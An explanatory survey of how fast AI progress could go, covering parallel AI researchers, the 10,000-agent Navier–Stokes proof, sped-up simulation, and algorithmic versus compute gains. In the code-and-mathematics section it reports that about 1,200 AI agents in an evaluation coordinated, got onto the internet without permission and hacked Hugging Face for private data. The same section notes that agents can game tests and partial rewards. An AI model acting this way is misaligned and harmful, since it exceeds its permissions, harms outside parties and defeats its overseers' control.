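| Faster than technology in general, but slower than research effort | Progress still explodes, but more slowly |
| Only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth | Progress may be faster, but it does not keep accelerating |

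Trammell sees at least two obstacles to parallel work in AI research. First, training runs and experiments contain calculations that have to wait for earlier ones. More chips allow more experiments at the same time, but shortening each one takes faster chips or some other advance. Second, researchers have to avoid repeating one another's work, learn from one another's results and agree on what to try next. Automation would probably make this coordination much easier all at once, since new copies of an AI researcher need no training and can share code and records immediately. After that, the amount of work that can usefully be done in parallel would grow only as fast as further research allowed.

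Historical data are a poor guide to where the ceiling is, because the number of researchers has never multiplied by thousands within a few years. Trammell thinks that a shortage of researchers has usually limited research, and that parallelization technology has kept up with their slowly growing numbers. Chan and colleagues accept that their equations may fail for very large amounts of labour, because the equations imply that infinite labour would produce infinite progress, even though some problems must be solved in sequence.

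Trammell's argument applies only to gains from having more researchers. AI research could also speed up because each system became a better researcher, or because AI systems, unlike human employees, would not leave to found rival companies. Developers might also learn to make their models more varied. Copies of a model now tend to share the same biases, and Trammell suspects that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr.

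### Ten thousand agents on one problem

In September 2026, OpenAI showed how much parallel work can achieve in a favourable field. *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (OpenAI, 2026) describes how a group of about 10,000 AI agents settled a question about the equations of fluid flow that had been open for roughly 90 years. They proved that a fluid starting at rest, under a smooth outside force, can reach infinite speed in a finite time. The proof came 88 hours after OpenAI launched the first agents. Another model then took 17 hours to translate it into Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

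Ten thousand agents working for 88 hours would do about 100 agent-years of work. The true figure is probably lower, because OpenAI moved agents over from other problems partway through. An estimate based on tokens is much larger. The agents wrote about 130 billion tokens, which by Chan and colleagues' measure is 260,000 researcher-days, or roughly 1,000 years of full-time work. That is 1.3% of the tokens they think OpenAI could generate in a day, although this model may have cost more to run than most. OpenAI's Sébastien Bubeck estimated that the computation cost several million dollars, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*.

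OpenAI asked some groups of agents to prove that the flow always stays smooth and others to prove that it can break down, and it encouraged them to try different approaches. Agents could talk to others in their group. After a while, OpenAI used its coding tool Codex to collect each group's most useful ideas and pass them on to the other groups. The 10,000 agents sent 2.7 million messages, or around 270 each, so most pairs of agents cannot have exchanged a direct message.

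Mathematics suits this approach because no one has to wait for physical experiments and a computer can check a finished proof. Thousands of attempts can fail as long as one succeeds and the checker confirms it. If each attempt has a one-in-a-thousand chance of success, 1,000 independent attempts have a 63% chance of at least one success, and 10,000 are almost certain to produce one. Copies that share a blind spot are not independent, so variety among the groups was valuable. In most sciences, a promising idea is much harder to check. AI research falls in between, since a computer can score many results but each test takes time and uses chips.

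Even here, some of the work had to happen in order. Nearly 100 agents first spent about 50 hours solving a related problem, the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without friction. OpenAI then gave their solution to the agents working on Navier–Stokes. If both efforts began at about the same time, more than half of the 88 hours had passed before the larger group had this result to build on.

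People had also done years of the groundwork. Quanta Magazine reports that the proof relied heavily on a method that the mathematicians Luis Martínez-Zoroa and Diego Córdoba had been developing since Martínez-Zoroa's 2021 doctoral thesis. OpenAI began its effort after hearing rumours that others had solved two of the Millennium Prize problems. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster, who was working on closely related questions with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, has suggested that OpenAI may have benefited from their work, but OpenAI denies having seen it.

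Some theoretical work may be impossible to divide up. *How to parallelize inherently serial theory work* discusses a claim by the AI safety researcher Nate Soares that certain advances, such as Einstein's general relativity or Alexander Grothendieck's simplification of algebraic geometry, seem to need one researcher to think alone for years. The Navier–Stokes proof is not a clear counterexample, because the agents started from an existing method. But it does show that a few days of parallel work can be enough to complete a remaining step that the method's inventors could not.

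OpenAI also did not report how long 100 or 1,000 agents would have taken on the same problem, so it is unclear what the last 9,000 agents contributed. Trammell proposes an experiment to make this kind of comparison for AI research. Researchers would give larger and larger groups of AI agents the same well-defined task, such as making NanoGPT, a small language model, cheaper to train, and measure how far each group got in a fixed time. At some size, extra agents would mostly repeat each other's work or get in each other's way. Repeating the test with better coordination tools would show how much larger a group could get before that happened.

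## Training AI in simulations that run faster than real time

Computing speed also affects how quickly an AI system can gain experience. A learner driver gets an hour of practice in an hour, but a developer can put an AI system in a simulated car, run the simulation faster than real time, and run thousands of copies at once.

The usual method is reinforcement learning. An AI system, called an agent, observes a simulated world and chooses an action, and the simulator computes what happens next. The agent gets a score, or reward, for how well it is doing. A training algorithm then adjusts the agent's weights to make high-scoring actions more likely, and the agent tries again. Copies of the agent share their weights, so each one benefits from what the others have tried.

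If 1,000 copies each run at 100 times real time, they get through 100,000 days of experience in a day, or about 274 years. The total depends on the available computing power. If a developer can spend C operations per second, and each second in the simulated world costs c operations, including the agent's own thinking, then:

simulated seconds per real second = C/c

A developer can use extra computing power to run copies of the simulation faster or to run more of them. But if the simulated world takes ten times as much computation, the same chips produce a tenth as many simulated years.

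Long tasks also reduce how much an agent can learn from those years. With 274 years of experience a day, an agent can play 3.2 million 45-minute games but complete only 274 year-long projects. In a simulation running at 100 times real time, each project takes 3.65 days, and running more copies does not shorten that.

### Self-play in games

In self-play, an agent learns a game by playing against itself, so its opponent improves as it does. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that was given the rules of the game and began by playing random moves. For each position, its neural network estimated how promising each move was and who would win. Before each move, the program used these estimates to explore 800 possible continuations. Training then adjusted the network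 to predict both the moves favored by this search and the result of the game. The search usually chose better moves than the network alone, so the network improved by learning to predict them.

AlphaZero played 44 million games of chess against itself in nine hours, using 5,000 of Google's AI chips to play and 64 newer ones to train its network. It took 40 milliseconds to explore 800 continuations before each move. At an hour per game, 44 million games would take about 5,000 years. AlphaZero overtook Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs, after four hours of training. In a 100-game match against Stockfish, the fully trained version won 28 games and drew the rest. Its skill carried over fully to real chess because a computer can reproduce the rules exactly.

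OpenAI (2019) reports that its agent OpenAI Five experienced about 45,000 years of the team video game Dota 2 over ten months, at an average of 250 years a day. This used 800 petaflop/s-days of computation, or about 7 × 10²² operations. The acceleration came entirely from running many games at once. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) reports that each game ran at about half real time, because this let the machines run slightly more than twice as many at once. At that speed, 250 years a day requires about 180,000 simultaneous games.

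OpenAI Five beat the world champions 2–0 and then won 99.4% of 7,257 games against the public, counting those that its opponents abandoned. But it played a reduced version of Dota 2, with 17 of the 117 available characters. It also received the game state as numbers, because drawing the screen for every training game would have required many times more computation. OpenAI tried training with 25 characters, but the agent was not learning fast enough to reach professional level before the championship match.

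Agents also learn much less from each of these "years" than humans do. A person who has played for 10,000 hours has just over one year of experience, and OpenAI Five had about 40,000 times as much. A simulator that runs 40,000 times faster than real time would only just make up for such slow learning. OpenAI acknowledged that agents can need more experience than is practical to collect outside a simulation.

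### Robots trained on graphics chips

OpenAI needed thousands of GPUs to train on 250 years of play a day. A single consumer GPU can now simulate more than that if the simulated world is simple enough. *GPUSimBench* (Zhang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) measured seven robot simulators on a GPU with 12 gigabytes of memory. One of them, Genesis, ran 131,072 copies of a robot arm at a combined 11.1 million steps a second. Each step covered a hundredth of a second, so the copies together produced about 305 years of simulated time a day, although each one ran slightly slower than real time. This figure is for the physics alone and doesn't include generating camera images or training an AI.

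The table converts the results for six of the seven simulators into simulated years per day. The seventh was the slowest in both speed tests. The last column comes from a separate accuracy test.

| Simulator | Robot arm, years per day | 27 falling cubes, years per day | Average error in cube positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genesis | 305 | 0.6 | 4.8 cm |
| MuJoCo Warp | 97 | 4.5 | 4.2 cm |
| MJX | 52 | 0.15 | 4.0 cm |
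| Isaac Lab | 51 | 13 | 5.4 cm |
| ManiSkill | 4 | 2 | 2.5 cm |
| Madrona | Not supported | 13 | 212 cm |

Replacing the arm with a stack of cubes that fall and knock into each other cuts Genesis's output by a factor of about 500. Contact between objects takes a lot of computation and is hard to simulate accurately. To test accuracy, Zhang and colleagues rolled a steel ball into a stack of real wooden cubes, each two centimetres wide, and compared the cubes' final positions with the simulators' predictions. Even the most accurate simulator was off by more than the width of a cube on average. Madrona, which was narrowly the fastest with the falling cubes, had too little friction, so the cubes kept sliding. An agent trained there could learn to move objects across a table with a light tap, which would fail on a real table.

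Walking is easier to simulate, because a walking robot normally touches the world only with its feet. In *Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes* (Seo, Sferrazza and colleagues, 2025), humanoid robots learn to walk on rough ground and stay upright when pushed after 15 minutes of training on one GPU. The controllers worked on two models of real robot. During training, Seo and colleagues randomly varied the friction, the robot's mass and the delay before it responded to commands. This technique, called domain randomisation, trains an agent under a range of simulated conditions in the hope that real conditions fall within that range. It also makes the task harder to learn, so compensating for the simulator's inaccuracy uses up some of the time saved by its speed.

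Handling objects takes much more computation. *OmniContact* (2026) trains a humanoid to carry boxes and push suitcases, which takes about 36 hours on four GPUs of the same type, nearly 600 times as much GPU time. The real robot also needed a motion-capture system to track its position and the object's, both of which are already available in a simulator.

A robot that relies on its own camera has to train on images, which makes simulation at least ten times slower. *VIRAL* (Xue, Ben and colleagues, 2025) limited this slowdown by training in two stages. On 16 GPUs, a "teacher" agent with access to the exact position of everything learned to walk between two tables, put down one object and pick up another. Its success rate stayed below 10% unless its practice runs started from moments in 200 demonstrations that people had recorded in the simulator. A "student" agent then learned, on 64 GPUs,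 to imitate the teacher from camera images. Training with much less computing power often failed. On a real robot, the student succeeded in 54 of 59 consecutive attempts. An expert controlling the robot remotely always succeeded but took slightly longer per attempt.

Performance may be lower in unfamiliar places. *FetchMan* (Rayyan, Li and colleagues, 2026) used more than 150,000 simulated scenes to train a robot to walk to an object and grasp it. The robot succeeded 73.3% of the time in real rooms it had never seen. Besides its speed, the simulator let the researchers start eight attempts from exactly the same situation, which no one can do in a real room. They could then compare the scores, knowing that any difference came from the agent's own choices.

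Robot developers usually have to train a controller in simulation, try it on a real robot, correct the simulator's errors and train again. Xue and colleagues, for example, found that their robot's geared fingers moved differently from the simulated ones. They recorded the real hand opening and closing, then adjusted the simulation until the movements matched. Faster simulation shortens only the training step. If training takes 15 minutes and the rest of the cycle takes a day, instant training would shorten the cycle by about 1%.

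### Learned world models

Developers can also build a simulator from recordings of the world instead of equations, by training a neural network called a "world model" to predict what an agent would see after each action. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) describes Dreamer 4, an agent trained this way to play the video game Minecraft. The world model learned from 2,541 hours of human play. The agent first learned to imitate the players, then practised inside the world model without interacting with the game itself. The networks trained on 256 to 1,024 of Google's AI chips.

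Hafner and colleagues then tested the agent in the real game, in 1,000 one-hour episodes. It made an iron pickaxe in 29% of them and found a diamond in 0.7%. Experienced players need about 20 minutes on average to find a diamond. Finding one takes more than 20,000 mouse and keyboard actions, and no agent had previously done it by learning only from recordings. The agent also performed better with practice inside the world model than with imitation alone, especially at the hardest goals.

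Training inside the world model was only slightly faster than real time. The model produces 21 frames a second on one H100 GPU, and Minecraft runs at 20. At that speed, a developer would need nearly 100,000 copies of the model to generate 274 years of experience a day. The main benefit of a learned world model is that an agent can make mistakes without real consequences, which is valuable when the agent controls a robot.

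The model also makes mistakes. Its memory covers only the last 9.6 seconds, and items in the player's inventory sometimes change for no reason. Such errors are a particular problem in reinforcement learning, because training reinforces whatever earns a reward, including actions that work only because the model is wrong. To limit this problem, Hafner and colleagues trained the model to predict events from a random sample of play, since one trained mainly on successes would predict success too often. They also discouraged the agent from straying far from human behaviour, which helps to keep it in situations similar to the model's training data but limits how much it can discover.

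*Imagined Autocurricula* (2025) reports good results for agents trained entirely inside a world model and then tested in environments that the model had not learned from. However, practising in unselected imagined worlds was inefficient, so the training method had to choose which ones were worth practising in.

### Code and mathematics

A coding agent can practise on a real computer, so it does not need a simulated workplace. It writes a program and earns a reward if the program passes a set of tests. In mathematics, a proof checker such as Lean can take the place of the tests. Rewards like these are called verifiable because a computer can check the work automatically.

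Verifiable rewards have become more important as other training data run short. Chan and colleagues expect the supply of internet text to grow too slowly to sustain even the current rate of AI progress after 2028. They attribute much of the recent progress in coding and mathematics to models learning from their own successful attempts. These skills can carry over directly, since a valid proof is also valid outside training.

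Even a perfect checker is useful only if the model sometimes succeeds. In the method that Rayyan and colleagues used for their robot, which is also common in training language models, the algorithm compares several attempts at the same task and reinforces the better ones. If all of them pass or all of them fail, it learns nothing. With eight attempts and a probability p of passing each time, the chance of a mixed result is:

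1 − p⁸ − (1 − p)⁸

This is 99% for a problem the model solves half the time, 8% for one it solves once in a hundred attempts, and 0.8% for one it solves once in a thousand. Training on problems far too hard for the model therefore uses a lot of computation and teaches it very little. Developers need a steady supply of problems that are just hard enough, which people or software must write.

Longer tasks take more tokens and more time per attempt. By Chan and colleagues' estimates, OpenAI could generate enough tokens for about 20 million attempts a day at a task that takes a researcher one working day. For a three-month project, the same tokens would be enough for about 300,000 attempts. A model that writes 60 tokens a second would need about six days to finish each project and receive its final score. Developers can reward progress along the way, as OpenAI did in Dota 2 by giving points for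 collecting resources. But these partial rewards are based on developers' guesses about what leads to success, and an agent may learn to collect them without finishing the task.

A program may pass every test without doing what its user wanted. Agents may also break out of their environment. Chan and colleagues describe an incident in which OpenAI gave about 1,200 internal agents cybersecurity tests to complete separately. The agents coordinated through a makeshift message board, got onto the internet without permission and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to obtain private information. This happened during evaluation, but agents in training could exploit the same kinds of weakness. If an exploit earned a reward, training would make agents more likely to repeat it.

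### Facts that a simulator cannot supply

Zhang and colleagues had to measure the friction of the wood in a laboratory before they could simulate the ball and cubes. Their simulators could then calculate the effects of that friction, but no amount of simulated time would have revealed how rough the wood was. Learned world models have the same limitation. They can combine what is in their recordings in new ways, but they have no reliable information about what the recordings leave out.

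An agent can learn chess entirely in simulation, because the rules are the only facts it needs. In biology, Chan and colleagues expect that progress may depend on feedback from the real world, which is slower, noisier or more expensive. A simulator can still help narrow down which experiments are worth doing. AI research is closer to chess in this respect, because its experiments run on computers.

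### Simulating evolution

The most ambitious use of fast simulation would be to repeat the evolution of intelligence. Evolution is an unguided process that produced human minds, so a fast enough simulation of it might do the same within a year. Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, estimated how much computing power this would take.

They began with the number of neurons alive at any one time. There are about 10¹⁹ insects, and giving each one as many neurons as a fruit fly makes 10²⁴. Adding other animals brings the total to about 10²⁵. Simulating a neuron very simply takes about 1,000 operations a second, and fitting a billion years into one year means running a billion times faster than real time:

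10²⁵ neurons × 10³ operations per second × 10⁹ = 10³⁷ operations per second

This simulation would need about 10³⁷ operations per second, or 10²² H100s running at about 10¹⁵ each. Shulman and Bostrom estimate that it would need 10³¹ to 10⁴⁴ operations per second, depending on how detailed the simulated neurons are. The lower figure looks too low, since even the crudest neuron model they mention gives 10³⁴.

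The AI researcher Ajeya Cotra later made a smaller estimate. *Examining Evolution as an Upper Bound for AGI Timelines* explains that Cotra treated the typical animal in evolutionary history as a tiny worm, so all the nervous systems alive at once would do about 10²⁵ operations a second. Over 10¹⁶ seconds of evolution, that makes 10⁴¹ operations, compared with about 3 × 10⁴⁴ in Shulman and Bostrom's estimate using simple neurons. Even by Cotra's estimate, ten million H100s would run the simulation about a thousand times slower than real time.

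These figures are probably too low, because they count only nervous systems, while natural selection acts on whole animals in their surroundings. *Examining Evolution* argues that a heart or a predator can affect which genes survive just as much as a brain can, so a faithful simulation would have to include them. Using robot bodies in the real world would remove the need to simulate an environment, but Shulman and Bostrom point out that evolution could then take millions of years.

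The estimates could also be much too high. Evolution had no goal of producing intelligence, and much of it involved other things, such as the contest between immune systems and parasites. Engineers could select for intelligence directly, in a simple artificial world designed to reward it. Shulman and Bostrom accept that this could greatly reduce the computation needed, but can't tell whether the reduction would be a factor of 10⁵, 10¹⁰ or 10²⁵. The estimate is therefore too uncertain to establish whether evolving an AI system is feasible, but it does show that copying evolution without major shortcuts is far out of reach.

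Intelligence may also have evolved on Earth through luck. Intelligent beings will always find that intelligence evolved on their planet, even if that happens on only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ planets with life. If it is that rare, simulating a single Earth would almost certainly fail to produce it. Shulman and Bostrom find some evidence against such extreme luck. Octopuses and crows evolved complex learning separately. Their last common ancestor, which was also ours, was a worm-like creature that lived at least 560 million years ago. But no other line of animals has reached human-level intelligence, so the later steps may still have been very unlikely.

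### Simulating a society of researchers

Simulating a society of AI researchers would take much less computation than simulating evolution, because developers would start with minds that already work. Suppose 10,000 researchers work for a century, at 250 days a year. By Chan and colleagues' figures, OpenAI could generate enough tokens for all their thinking in less than two weeks. However, each researcher's 25,000 working days would have to run in sequence, which would take between six and seven years at 60 tokens a second, or about five months at 1,000.

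The simulation would also have to include whatever the researchers study. In Hutter's thought experiment, a society's surroundings speed up along with its inhabitants, so a computer has to simulate both. Mathematicians would need little beyond a proof checker. Chemists would need simulated chemistry, and their discoveries would be only as reliable as the simulation. AI researchers would need to train models, but training is already a computation, so moving it into a simulated world would not make it faster or reduce the number of chips it needs.

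## How much of AI progress comes from compute and how much from algorithms

Automated researchers could speed up AI progress without waiting for new chips if that progress comes mainly from better algorithms, but they would soon have to wait for factories to make more chips if it comes mainly from more compute. To separate the two contributions, researchers measure how much the training compute needed to reach a fixed level of capability falls each year. "Algorithms" here means everything except the amount of computation, including the model's design, the training method and usually the choice of data.

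### A worked example

Researchers usually compare the efficiency of algorithms at a fixed pretraining loss. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a language model learns to predict the next token in a huge body of text, and loss measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen. Researchers train newer designs until they match an old model's loss, then compare how many operations each needed.

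The 700-fold fall in the cost of matching GPT-2 that Cunningham and colleagues report is equivalent to about nine and a half halvings in seven years, or one every nine months. Over much of the same period, developers were also using more compute. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, cite an estimate that training compute for notable models grew 4.1-fold a year. Combining the two gives:

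4.1 × 2.55 ≈ 10.5

Each year, a typical new model was as good as one trained with the previous year's algorithms and 10.5 times the previous year's compute. Because the gains from compute and algorithms multiply, the fairest way to divide the credit is to count doublings. Compute contributed about 2.0 doublings a year and algorithms about 1.35, so algorithms account for roughly 40% of the total.

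Ho and colleagues (2024) found a similar split over a longer period. They estimated that algorithms became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023, while training compute grew about 10 million-fold. That is about 14 doublings from algorithms and 23 from compute.

### Why the estimates differ

Most estimates of the yearly gain from better algorithms are around threefold. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* quotes three between about three- and fourfold, including a 2025 guess by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. But the range of estimates is much wider. Cunningham and colleagues list figures from Ho and colleagues, Whitfill and colleagues (2025), Gundlach and colleagues, and Ho (2026). The table adds the sixfold estimate in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, which Ho and colleagues published in December 2025.

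| Estimate | What it covers | Gain per year | Compute needed halves every |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues, small models | Pretraining | 1.5-fold | 21 months |
| Gundlach and colleagues, largest models | Pretraining | 2.5-fold | 9 months |
| Cost of GPT-2's loss, 2019–2026 | Pretraining | 2.5-fold | 9 months |
| Ho and colleagues (2024) | Pretraining | 3-fold | 8 months |
| Whitfill and colleagues (2025) | All stages of training | 3.5-fold | 7 months |
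| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | Benchmark scores | 6-fold | 5 months |
| Ho (2026) | All stages of training | 10-fold | 4 months |

The higher figures come from measures that include improvements made after pretraining. Epoch AI combines scores on many benchmarks into a single capability index, then uses data on training compute to estimate how much of the improvement came from compute and how much from software. Better reinforcement learning raises benchmark scores but does not change pretraining loss. The method is limited by its compute data, because companies rarely disclose how much compute they used and outside estimates for models since 2024 are uncertain.

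Developers with the biggest budgets tend to use the best algorithms, so statistical analyses of historical data can also easily overstate how much of the gain came from algorithms rather than compute. Gundlach and colleagues cite an argument that correcting for this might cut the 22,000-fold estimate by about a factor of ten, which would lower the yearly gain to roughly twofold.

Better data may account for much of the improvement. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models, pairing each year's public model designs with each year's public text collections. Between 2019 and 2025, better data cut the compute needed for a given benchmark score by a factor of 12, and better model designs by a factor of 3.7. The 2019 collection was about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. By 2025, developers were drawing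 on the whole web and training separate models to pick out the most useful text.

Patel and Han don't conclude that work on models mattered less. They think its main contribution was making very large training runs possible, since at that size calculations can become unstable and memory can run out. They also suspect that carefully selecting data helps small models most, because large ones have enough capacity to learn from messier text.

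### Gains that appear only at large scale

Gundlach and colleagues tried to work out which inventions had produced the 22,000-fold gain. They took a small Transformer, the type of neural network behind nearly all of today's language models, and replaced its modern components with older ones. Most changes made less than a twofold difference. The gains also overlapped. Multiplied together, they implied that the modern Transformer would be 21.7 times as efficient as an LSTM, the type of network it replaced, but the measured figure was 7.9.

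This seems to be because the Transformer's advantage grows with scale. It needed 7.9 times less compute than the LSTM to reach an easy loss target, and 29 times less to reach a harder one. Gundlach and colleagues extended these trends to the training budgets of 2023 and could account for a 3,360-fold gain since the LSTM. The switch to Transformers contributed a factor of 352. A further factor of 3.7 came from "Chinchilla scaling", the discovery that developers with more compute should increase training data as fast as model size. Together these two changes make up 88% of the gain, measured in doublings.

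An algorithm like this can produce steady measured progress long after its invention. Suppose the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM doubled with every tenfold increase in compute. With compute budgets growing 4.1-fold a year, efficiency measured against the LSTM would double about every 20 months even if nobody discovered anything new. Efficiency measured against an early Transformer would not change.

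These results extrapolate far beyond the experiments, in which the largest model had 29 million parameters, about 14,000 times fewer than Llama 3.1 405B. The 3,360-fold total also leaves a factor of more than six unexplained. But the experiments show that an efficiency gain measured at one scale may not hold at another.

### Progress with a fixed number of chips

In a software intelligence explosion, AI systems would improve algorithms while the stock of chips stayed the same. If better algorithms produce gains only with more compute, progress would then be slower than we would expect from past progress.

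Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, illustrates the problem with invented numbers. Suppose a new design makes training 1.1 times as efficient at small scale but four times as efficient at large scale. If developers invent it and then use 1,000 times as much compute, they will record a fourfold efficiency gain, but without the extra compute they would have gained only a factor of 1.1. Forecasters use past efficiency gains to estimate r, which determines whether automated research can outrun diminishing returns, so overstating those gains makes a software intelligence explosion look more likely than it is.

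Davidson nonetheless expects the error to be small, because AI companies probably compare each new model with a recent one. In another invented example, a company uses 10²⁵ operations to train its best model in 2025 and 3 × 10²⁵ in 2026. Its 2025 algorithms would have needed 10²⁶ operations to match the newer model, so the 2026 algorithms appear 3.3 times as efficient. To remove the effect of scale, the company trains a smaller model with its 2026 algorithms and only 10²⁵ operations. The 2025 algorithms would have needed 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations to match this smaller model, so at constant compute the 2026 algorithms are 2.5 times as efficient. Measured in doublings, the gain at constant compute is about three-quarters of the apparent gain.

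Nobody outside the companies knows the real proportion. The estimates by Gundlach and colleagues suggest a larger correction, since a gain of 1.5-fold a year gives less than half as many doublings as 2.5-fold. But that compares small models with large ones. A leading company whose chip supply stopped growing would still work at large scale and could use every algorithm that already works well there. It would lose only the extra gains that come from continuing to scale up.

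Algorithms can also improve at a fixed scale. In the NanoGPT speedrun, programmers compete to train a small language model to a set loss in the shortest time. *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* (Gundlach) finds that record times have fallen almost entirely because training needs fewer operations, rather than because programmers get more operations per second from the chips.

### Training compute and pretraining loss in 2026

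In December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that algorithmic progress has dominated the recent growth in capabilities. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, including some that were the most capable in the world at the time. In principle, 100,000 H100 GPUs could perform 10²⁶ operations in 12 days.

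According to backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, the figure includes reinforcement learning. A reply points out that because the claim covers only "most" models, Anthropic's largest, Mythos and Fable, could have used more compute. Outsiders had generally assumed that Claude models took more compute than this. If they overestimated a model's compute by a factor of three, they underestimated its efficiency by the same factor.

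Compute matters even when training a model takes little of it, because developers also need it to find better algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that 10% of the compute OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went into final training runs. The rest went into experiments and other training that did not directly produce a released model. An improvement counted as "algorithmic" may therefore have taken a lot of compute to discover. Kaplan calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

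Two weeks earlier, OpenAI had published its own data in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), which argues that progress in prediction is the key to understanding progress in AI. It gives the pretraining loss of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5, all measured on the same sample of OpenAI's own code, which was excluded from their training. The figures below come from overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). The last column converts each loss into the typical probability the model assigned to the correct next token, assuming that OpenAI used natural logarithms.

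| Model | Loss | Typical probability of the correct token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% |
| The model that began producing major results in mathematics | 0.76 | 47% |
| Level at which OpenAI expects further "transformative capabilities" | 0.68–0.70 | 50–51% |

*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for METR, fits two straight lines to the data. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. At the new rate, OpenAI would get from 0.76 to its next threshold in about five months, compared with about three years at the old rate.

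Progress has been more uneven than the earlier line suggests. Loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later (Mowshowitz 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*). OpenAI's models improved enormously in those years, so nearly all the gains must have come from later stages of training. For example, GPT-4o and o3 had about the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on a capability index (Lorica 2026, *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*). Reinforcement learning produced much of that difference.

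There are also doubts about the measurements. OpenAI acknowledges that its sample of code is small, and Ord has suggested that the shape of the curve may be an artefact, though Mowshowitz thinks this unlikely. Between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, OpenAI also changed how it divides text into tokens. Longer tokens are harder to predict, so without a correction, the change would have hidden some of the earlier progress and made the later fall look steeper by comparison.

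### Faster growth in measured capabilities

Capabilities began to improve faster well before pretraining loss did. METR measures capabilities by time horizon, the length of task a model completes half the time, based on how long the task takes a skilled human. *METR Time Horizons* reports that the doubling time fell from about seven months to about four for models released in 2024 and 2025, and to about three for those from 2025 alone. In a year, a one-hour horizon would grow to about three hours at the original rate, and to almost eleven if it doubled every three and a half months.

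AXRP's *47* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of 4 hours and 50 minutes in late 2025. About five months later, METR estimated Claude Mythos Preview's time horizon at "at least" 16 hours, according to an Anthropic article on 53AI. These figures imply that the time horizon doubled every three months or less, but METR had too few long tasks to measure the new model precisely.

The trend in task length also depends on how reliable a model has to be. A commenter on *METR Time Horizons* observes that the length of tasks that models complete 80% of the time grew quickly for a while, then appeared to return to its earlier growth rate after OpenAI's o3. Some METR staff suspect that measurement noise has inflated the recent figures for 50% success.

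On Epoch AI's broader index, GPT-5 scores 150 and GPT-5.4 Pro, released seven months later, scores about 158.6. Epoch AI finds that the best score began rising 90% faster in April 2024, and that time horizons began growing 40% faster in October 2024.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) checked whether the acceleration was real by fitting eight kinds of curve to the early part of each record and testing how well they predicted the rest. For the index, time horizons and a set of mathematics tests, the best fit was a pair of straight lines, one for ordinary models and one for "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. A single straight line fitted best on a fourth measure, WeirdML, which tests whether models can solve unusual machine-learning problems in five attempts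 without outside tools.

### What caused the acceleration

Reasoning training is the best explanation for the acceleration in AI progress in 2024. The timing fits, and progress sped up in programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers and reinforcement learning works well. The WeirdML benchmark shows no acceleration, which may be because it tests models under conditions that developers had not focused on in training. It also has only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so an acceleration could be hard to detect.

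This explanation may also account for a later acceleration at Anthropic. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a collection of posts that continued into 2026, points out that OpenAI's progress on Epoch's index roughly doubled in speed in 2024, while Anthropic's did so only in late 2025. If Anthropic expanded its reasoning training later than OpenAI did, both companies had the same speed-up at different times, though many people attribute Anthropic's to AI coding agents helping with research.

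A speed-up from reasoning training could be temporary. The reinforcement learning it relies on began as a small part of training, so developers could increase it much faster than their total compute. *METR Time Horizons* predicted that progress would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a large share of the compute budget.

Developers have also spent more on running their models, which can now reason for longer on each task. Redwood Research's *Most recent progress probably isn't from unsustainable inference scaling* argues that this spending probably doesn't explain most of the gains. A commenter there suggests checking whether the cost of running models has doubled at least as quickly as their time horizons, as it should have if spending were the main cause of longer horizons.

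Neither explanation accounts for the fall in OpenAI's pretraining loss, because that loss reflects the model before reinforcement learning and does not depend on how long the model reasons. AI systems may have helped OpenAI's researchers find better methods, or OpenAI may have been catching up. gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that the company had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of human research at once. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described a model from around March 2026 in similar terms. Loss fell by about 0.06 a year over the whole record, from 0.99 in 2022 to 0.76 in 2026. If gw is right, that average is a better guide to the future than 0.156.

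Anthropic's data might help settle the question, since its pretraining had a different history. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report on Kaplan's article, describes a sharp drop in loss for an unreleased model from November. But a larger training run could also have caused that drop.

METR examined confidential evidence at Anthropic for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic removed from the report most of the evidence that METR considered most informative, and METR says much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) redraws the report's graph of Anthropic's capability scores and shows that one large jump with the first Mythos model, followed by progress 1.63 times as fast as before, fits the data quite well. A jump like that could come from a bigger model, in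 which case AI assistance would explain less of the acceleration.

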